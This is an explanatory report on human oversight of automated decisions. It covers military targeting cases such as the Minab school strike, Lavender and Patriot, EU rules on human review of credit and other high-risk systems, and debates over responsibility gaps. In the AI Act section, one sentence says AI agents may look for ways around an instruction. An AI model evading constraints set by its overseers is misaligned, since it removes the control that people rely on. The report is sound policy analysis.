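Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. A useful question would be how often reviewers reject a proposed target and why. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking, so the armed forces would also have to test their reviewers. In an exercise, the forces could add known civilian sites to target lists and count how many the reviewers catch. Medical researchers run a similar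 test when they plant errors in AI advice. If reviewers working at wartime speed approved most of the planted sites, their approval of real targets would do little to protect civilians.

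## What have shared military decisions got right and wrong?

Most public evidence about shared military decisions comes from real operations, including some that ended in disaster and some that saved lives. The older cases involved rule-based software, and AI's involvement is still unproven even in the newest case, the US strike on a school in Minab.

### A school on a list of military targets

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

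The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that label to set the missiles' coordinates without checking it against recent images. A preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and that outdated data had led to the error.

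Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) and Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated higher Iranian figures from before the local prosecutor revised them in April.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | At least 157 | 123 were children |
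| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
| Earlier official Iranian figure, in Airwars | 168 | The prosecutor later replaced it |
| Iranian state media, in CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Included scores of civilians |

### What the reviewers could have seen

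The officers who planned the strike probably had far more than a few seconds to consider it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials explain that a fixed site like the Minab base would normally come from a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinized. People would then have reviewed the site again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did, and a reviewer who saw only the site's old entry on the target list would have had little reason to ask.

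The school was easy to identify. A scan of Iranian business listings found it, and an internet search would have too. The military may also have had the information in its own files, since The Decoder reports that it missed a note identifying the school.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had also received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), the military still added the targets to a strike list shortly before the attack.

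### The unproven role of AI

In March 2026, officials thought AI was unlikely to have caused the error in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. Investigators had examined whether an AI model or data-processing program was to blame, according to The New York Times (2026), and The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) calls human error the key factor. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can take in far more information than a team of analysts.

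Later reports complicated that account. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had nearly finished their work and blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence that its Maven software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he didn't know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

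The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, as O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what "over-reliance on AI" means. Software might have proposed the building because of the old label, or officers might have assumed that any target on the screen had passed a check that nobody had made. Just Security raises the possibility that an AI tool repeated the agency's mistake and made it look carefully analysed, so that a human error became harder to doubt.

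The Asser Institute points out that targeting systems of this kind can flag the age of their data and prompt users to fetch newer images. If officers did rely on such a system at Minab, someone may have failed to set it up properly. That would also be a human failure, but the people responsible might never have seen the target.

### Did speed remove the chance to catch the error?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that this leads to mistakes.

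This argument is weaker than it first appears for Minab, because the label had been wrong for about ten years and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Militaries have also made this kind of error when working more slowly and without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

The number of targets is a more plausible part of the explanation. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check one target against recent images and other sources. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 hours, or two and a half eight-hour days for 100 analysts. A force that plans a war in advance has time for these checks, but a commander in a hurry may be tempted to skip them. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the military had a chance to catch the old data and passed it up. Targeting software could still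 have contributed by letting planners prepare more strikes than their analysts could check.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

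After Minab, the first two stages of the damage assessment worked. Within a week, they indicated that the United States had hit the school, CNN reports. But by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it needed more time because the failures went back years.

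### Who has answered for Minab?

No one has been held publicly accountable for the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called on the Pentagon in July to release its findings. Crust News reports that in September a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

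The CIA, which had proposed the target in the Belgrade bombing, took 11 months to dismiss one officer and discipline six others. Someone could therefore still be held accountable for Minab after nine months of silence, but that silence has given other officers little chance to learn from the case. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would at least stop the command under investigation from deciding when to release the results.

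ProPublica describes another lost safeguard, a military programme to reduce civilian deaths that was still being prepared when the Trump administration sidelined it in 2025. Nobody can know whether its staff would have spotted the school, but checking old assumptions about who uses a building is part of such a programme's job.

### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. The officers described a machine-learning system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

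One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. A man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone could easily pass this check.

According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. The officers also said commanders could lengthen or shorten the list by changing the score that counted as suspicious. Whoever set that threshold therefore held much of the authority, as with a bank's cut-off score.

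The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. The military said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

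The two accounts disagree about the system's purpose, but both could be right about the reviews, since officers under pressure may not follow written rules. The witnesses were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how long reviews took. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the times of its approvals and the share of names that analysts rejected. Abraham reported no case in which an officer was held accountable for approving a wrong name.

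### Maven's accuracy compared with human analysts

The best-known published accuracy figures for Maven are old, coming from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. In the same article, a Ukrainian drone developer says automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because they are camouflaged.

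Image recognition has improved since then, so the 2026 version may no longer make four mistakes in every ten identifications. The figures measure whether software recognises an object in an image, such as a vehicle, so they don't explain the reported error at Minab, which was an old label in a database.

The figures for the 2024 software, however, were a strong reason for careful human review. In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone mainly when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Analysts who were right 84% of the time could have corrected many of Maven's errors, but only if they had time to look at the images themselves.

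### The Patriot crews that trusted a label

In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq after software misclassified them. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar, uses programmed rules to classify them and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's flight path fitted the system's very broad criteria for such a missile. Its identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot battery lacked some of the codes and communications equipment it needed to recognise friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

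Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat and neglected threats specific to Iraq and the detection of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry blamed the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the training and the equipment. It did not treat the crew as a "moral crumple zone", some researchers' term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

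Ten days later, another battery killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy Hornet, after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre explains that a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode. The system then fired by itself, although the people involved thought they would still decide whether to fire.

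In 2005, a review of Patriot's performance by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, and Patriot succeeded against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign. Even if the software had mislabelled only one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been about friendly aircraft, which is far too many for a crew to fire without a second source of information.

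### The *Vincennes* crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

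The ship was fighting small Iranian boats at the time, and the crew had heard warnings about a possible air attack. One crew member probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner. Once the crew expected an attack by a fighter, they seem to have interpreted new information to fit that expectation. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Captain David Carlson, on a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft harmless.

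The US Navy's investigation attributed the mistake mainly to stress and human error, but the design of the Aegis software also made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so a crew member had to compare successive readings. Some later analysts also suspect a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that the system assigns to aircraft. The system had changed the airliner's number and given the old one to a distant plane that really was descending. If Rogers asked about the old number, he could have received accurate data about that plane and thought it described the airliner.

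Nobody faced a court-martial. Investigators recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, decided against it. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

The Patriot crews would have done better to doubt their system, and the *Vincennes* crew to look at theirs more closely, so general advice to trust computers more, or to trust them less, could not have prevented both mistakes. A separate check on one fact might have helped in each case, such as a call to a unit that could recognise the Tornado, or a second person reading out the airliner's altitude.

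### Who trusts the machine too much?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that knowing a little about AI can be worse than knowing nothing about it. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how well tested they said the adviser was.

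People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. Participants' confidence in their own judgment, the difficulty of the task and how the AI was described also affected whether they changed their answers.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained officers might behave differently. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed in knowledge, and did not test what happens when someone learns more. Their results still give armed forces a reason to be wary of short introductory courses, because an officer who has seen a few impressive demonstrations but never watched the system fail may be the most likely to accept a wrong target.

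### Petrov's refusal to confirm an attack

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. He had watched the new system being built and knew that it had flaws. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that ground radars showed nothing, and that he didn't trust a system the military had rushed into service. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile flames.

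Stanislav Petrov's reasons for dismissing the 1983 Soviet missile alarm are a good model for an override, because they came from outside the system that raised the alarm. He also knew that an attack with only five missiles was unlikely, which the computer did not take into account.

Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war alone. He could not order a launch, and his superiors might also have dismissed a warning that no radar confirmed. The case is famous because he was right, and an officer who ignored a real attack for similar reasons would look reckless. By his own account, he was far from certain that the alarm was false. A single success can't show how often officers would judge such warnings correctly, but it shows the value of giving them a second source of information and permission to disbelieve the first.

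The Soviet military did little to encourage others to follow Petrov's example. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log up to date during the alarm, and he received no reward. Petrov believed that a reward would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system.

### Software that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force has also succeeded with the reverse arrangement, in which software overrules a person. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus so hard on a target that they miss a warning.

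The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control. Engineers designed it to act so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying. The pilot can also override it.

In 2016, a trainee pilot flying over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his jet went into a steep dive at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's software pulled the aircraft up before he had fully regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the software with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots.

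These claims are easier to check than most claims about shared decisions. Investigators can calculate from flight data where a diving aircraft would have hit the ground, whereas nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The software also uses no machine learning, and its task is narrow. Pilots almost never want to fly into the ground, and an unnecessary recovery usually delays them by only a few seconds.

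Choosing targets is much harder to automate safely, since a wrong strike can't be reversed and a building's use can change. But an armed force could borrow one feature of the collision system and let software interrupt a strike. If a public map showed a school at the target, the software could block the launch until an officer had looked at a recent image. An enemy might label its bases as schools, so the officer would need to be able to lift the block after checking.

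The Decoder reports that some targeting experts already hope to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a focus on civilian protection at Palantir, so suppliers may now be more willing to offer such features. At Minab, a false alarm from an automated map check would only have delayed one missile strike.

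## What must a legally required human overseer be able to do?

Lenders and courts in the EU have less freedom than armed forces to decide how much power a human reviewer gets, because two laws limit their choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions in which no person takes a real part. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will require that people be able to oversee certain systems. A reviewer who signs whatever the software recommends creates legal problems under both.

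### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example in the regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this right as a general prohibition, so a lender can break the rule even if no applicant complains.

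A lender may still automate such decisions if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule easily by having an employee sign every refusal. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines, adopted in 2018, that don't count a token gesture as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An officer who could overrule a score but never opens the file would fail the last requirement.

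### How a credit score became a decision

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

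The court considered Article 22's three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, which satisfied this condition.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

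A credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if an employee signs the refusal.

The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, would have no duty to explain it.

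Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. The court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between lenders' decisions and the scores doesn't prove strong reliance. In Dane County, bail decisions usually matched the tool's recommendation even when the court there hadn't seen it. A better test would compare how often a bank refuses low-scoring applicants with how often its officers would refuse the same people without seeing the score.

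The ruling didn't ban credit scoring, because the exceptions in Article 22 still apply. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption covers scores like SCHUFA's.

### What an applicant can find out

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case on how much a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides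 how much the applicant may see.

For example, an agency might tell the café owner who was refused a loan that her score would have been high enough without the eighteen-month dip in her earnings. She could then point out that she was on maternity leave. The explanation helps her only if somebody at the bank has the power to act on her answer.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. A lender may now automate most significant decisions if it tells applicants, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore loses less by admitting that a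 decision is automated, and has less reason to employ a token reviewer.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The GDPR covers whether a person took part in a decision, and the AI Act goes into more detail about what that person must be able to do. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities. The examples in the second column are not part of the law.

| The overseer must be able to | What a loan reviewer might need |
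|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Error rates for different kinds of applicant, and an alert if refusals suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Regular results showing how often they accept wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a 24% risk means and which facts produced it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The applicant's documents, time to read them and no penalty for disagreeing |
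| Intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | A stop button, or a manager on duty who can use one |

The second ability, to "remain aware" of automation bias, is the weakest safeguard because awareness doesn't prevent the bias, as the trial with AI-trained physicians showed. The law also requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much of each ability a bank's reviewer needs.

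Article 14 sets its strictest rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. *Recital 73*, an introductory passage of the AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override. This matters most for AI agents, which may look for ways around an instruction.

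Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The distinction matters because a software company can supply an override button that a bank then discourages its staff from pressing.

### Which systems count as high-risk

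The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Those relevant to law and finance are on a list in Annex III of the AI Act:

- systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance
- systems that help judges to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution
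- some systems for law enforcement, including those that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include share trading. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army can buy software that proposes targets even if the software does not meet Article 14's requirements for human oversight.

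Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that assesses the creditworthiness of companies only is not high-risk. If an EU café owner borrowed in her own name, Article 14 would cover software that examined her personal finances. If the café were a company and took out the loan itself, the software would fall outside the creditworthiness category, even if the lender also checked the owner's own credit as backing for the loan.

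### Adding a reviewer does not change the category

In the draft, the European Commission says that a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The system's category depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement can't change.

The AI Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, such as sorting documents or preparing for an assessment. How a person works with the system can help show that its task is minor. But software that produces a specific recommendation about a case is too influential to count as preparatory. The CJEU similarly refused to treat SCHUFA's score as a preparatory step. Providers can't qualify for an exemption by dividing the work among several AI agents, because the draft treats agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. The exemptions never apply to systems that profile people, as personal credit scoring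 does.

Bauer reads the draft as saying that a system stays high-risk if its reviewer cannot in practice overturn the output. The draft's general rule is broader, because the system stays high-risk even if the reviewer has full authority to overturn every output. The quality of review matters more under an exemption for software that checks finished human decisions against past patterns. If such software could lead to a changed decision, a person must first carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that also considers the evidence behind the original decision.

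The guidelines are not binding and deal only with classification. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Those will matter more to a bank that wants to know how long a reviewer should spend on each file.

### The delay to December 2027

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

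A model already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of it. A bank could therefore use an older credit model well into the 2030s without meeting these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The same regulation weakened a more general training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

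### A reviewer with 200 files a day

Suppose a bank in the EU gives one employee 200 personal loan applications to review in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes each. The reviewer sees the software's score and recommendation but not the applicant's documents. The bank expects reviewers to agree with the software at least 95% of the time, which allows at most ten overrides a day. If the software is wrong in 8% of cases, it makes 16 errors a day, so even a reviewer who spotted every error would have to let six stand to meet the target.

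Under the GDPR, the bank would probably fail to show that a person took a real part in these decisions, because the reviewer can't consider the relevant data and the target limits any authority the reviewer has to change the result. If the score comes from an outside agency, the target is also written evidence that the bank draws strongly on it. The bank would then need one of the three exceptions, and would have to offer applicants a better review than the one they had already received.

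The AI Act would lead to a similar conclusion for different reasons. The software company may have met every requirement of Article 14 by providing clear explanations and a working override button. The bank would be at fault under Article 26, because it denied its reviewer the necessary authority by hiding the documents and discouraging overrides. An inspector who checked only whether the bank had appointed and trained a reviewer would miss this. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that this is a basic weakness of Article 14, because regulators can observe procedures but not whether a person can catch an error.

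### What courts and regulators have enforced

Courts can reject token human review under the GDPR. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found no evidence that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Such rulings depend heavily on what records the company can produce.

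Regulators have also fined lenders for poorly explaining automated rejections. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not properly explain why software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit record and a high income. Hamburg's authority fined another lender €492,000 in a similar case in 2025. These lenders had automated the decisions openly, so the cases don't show how much a human reviewer must do.

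In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their own biases also affected their choices. This is strong evidence against relying on a reviewer to catch discrimination. The pattern may be invisible in any single file, so somebody has to compare results across hundreds of applicants.

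### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that such rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
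2. The evidence indicates that people mostly can't do the job. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice and don't reliably correct bias.
3. An agency can therefore satisfy the condition while the algorithm's errors continue.
4. The overseer's presence makes the algorithm look acceptable and gives the agency and its supplier someone else to blame.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's conclusion that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies can use it to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does. They also note that people can lose GDPR rights when a human takes part in a decision, since Article 22 and some rights to information apply only if the decision is solely automated. The AI Act partly fixes this by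 granting a right to an explanation of decisions that humans make using a high-risk system's output.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim, because skilled or well-informed reviewers, including some loan officers, have improved on a model's recommendations. The argument still works, though, because nobody checks whether the premise holds for a particular system before approving that system.

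The argument also depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight rule. If it would have had to defend the algorithm on its merits and failed, the rule did real damage. If it would have used the same algorithm with no reviewer, a weak reviewer may be a small improvement, provided the reviewer's overrides are right more often than wrong.

Green's alternative moves the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

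### Can an institution make oversight work?

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that many reviewers fail because of their working conditions. The bank in the example could cut the load to 40 files a day, or 12 minutes each, give the reviewer access to the documents and drop the target. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the reviewer needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. The bank's initial cost would not be small, because it would need five reviewers instead of one. Better conditions also don't guarantee better review, as the diagnostic trials with physicians showed.

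Another reply is that human review can be useful when an applicant asks for it. An applicant who uses Article 22's right to intervention has a reason to find the mistake and may know a fact the software lacked. The café owner knows about her maternity leave, which a reviewer working through 200 files would not know about. But this protects only people who know they can ask, so it can't replace checks on decisions about everyone else.

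Audits would help regulators assess an overseer's ability, which they can't see. Auditors could decide a random sample of files again from the original documents, without seeing the software's score or the reviewer's answer. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software, because a reviewer who always agrees has no overrides to audit. A bank could then judge reviewers by how often they were right, which would remove the incentive to agree with the software.

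Green's demand for evidence in advance is the strongest proposal, and a bank could meet it by testing its reviewers on old applications with known outcomes. If the trial used 2,500 applications, including 200 that the software got wrong, ten reviewers handling 40 files a day each could finish in just over six days. If they caught 150 of the errors, the bank could be fairly confident that their true catch rate is between 68% and 81%. If the trial included only 20 errors and they caught 15, the range would be 51% to 91%. The bank would also have to count how often reviewers wrongly overrule correct recommendations. If they did so for 7% of the 2,300 correct ones, they would create 161 new errors, slightly more than the 150 they caught.

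A trial like this has limits. People who know they are taking part may work harder than usual, so the bank would have to repeat it with test files hidden in the normal workload. The bank also knows the outcomes of old applications only for people who received a loan. Public approval suits a government agency better than a private lender, whose regulator would probably have to review the evidence instead.

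The strictest version of Green's proposal could also keep agencies from replacing a bad system with a better one. Loan officers and judges who work without software have never had to prove that they catch their own mistakes. If an agency must prove that a combination of AI and people works but may keep an untested human process, it may keep the process that makes more errors. A fairer rule would require the same test of both processes.

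## Can a shared decision leave nobody morally responsible?

A bank can test its software and its reviewers carefully, give the reviewers enough time, and still refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it. If everyone did their job well, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the mistake. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for moral blame, as distinct from legal liability.

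### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) sets out the general problem. People usually blame the user of a machine if it worked as its maker said it would, and the maker if it didn't. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he alone is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. The user knows from the instructions what to expect, and that knowledge gives him control.

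A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner did nothing wrong. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what happened, because the system had changed its own settings in use. The error wasn't a defect in the ordinary sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

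*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. In its main example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, although its orders were clear and its sensors worked. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concludes that it would be unfair or pointless to blame any of them.

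The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system can do harm that its maker, its commander and its user neither controlled nor could have foreseen.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning systems do.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death in it, because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible. Both philosophers accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias says that if a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. They worry that learning machines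 will make such cases common.

According to Sparrow, the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because an AI system has marked another aircraft as hostile. If the label was wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot deserves the blame for trusting it.

### Can the machine take the blame?

Few people would reject the third premise today. Sparrow argues that blaming a machine makes sense only if we could punish it, and that we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that other people took seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but a victim's family would hardly feel that justice had been done. If a robot could suffer, its destruction in battle would matter as a soldier's death does, so sending it in a soldier's place would still put someone at risk. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who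 act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this step. A developer may have good reason to retrain or withdraw a system that has done harm, but doing so is closer to repairing the system than to blaming it, and it leaves the victim's family with nobody to question.

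### Responsibility for taking the risk

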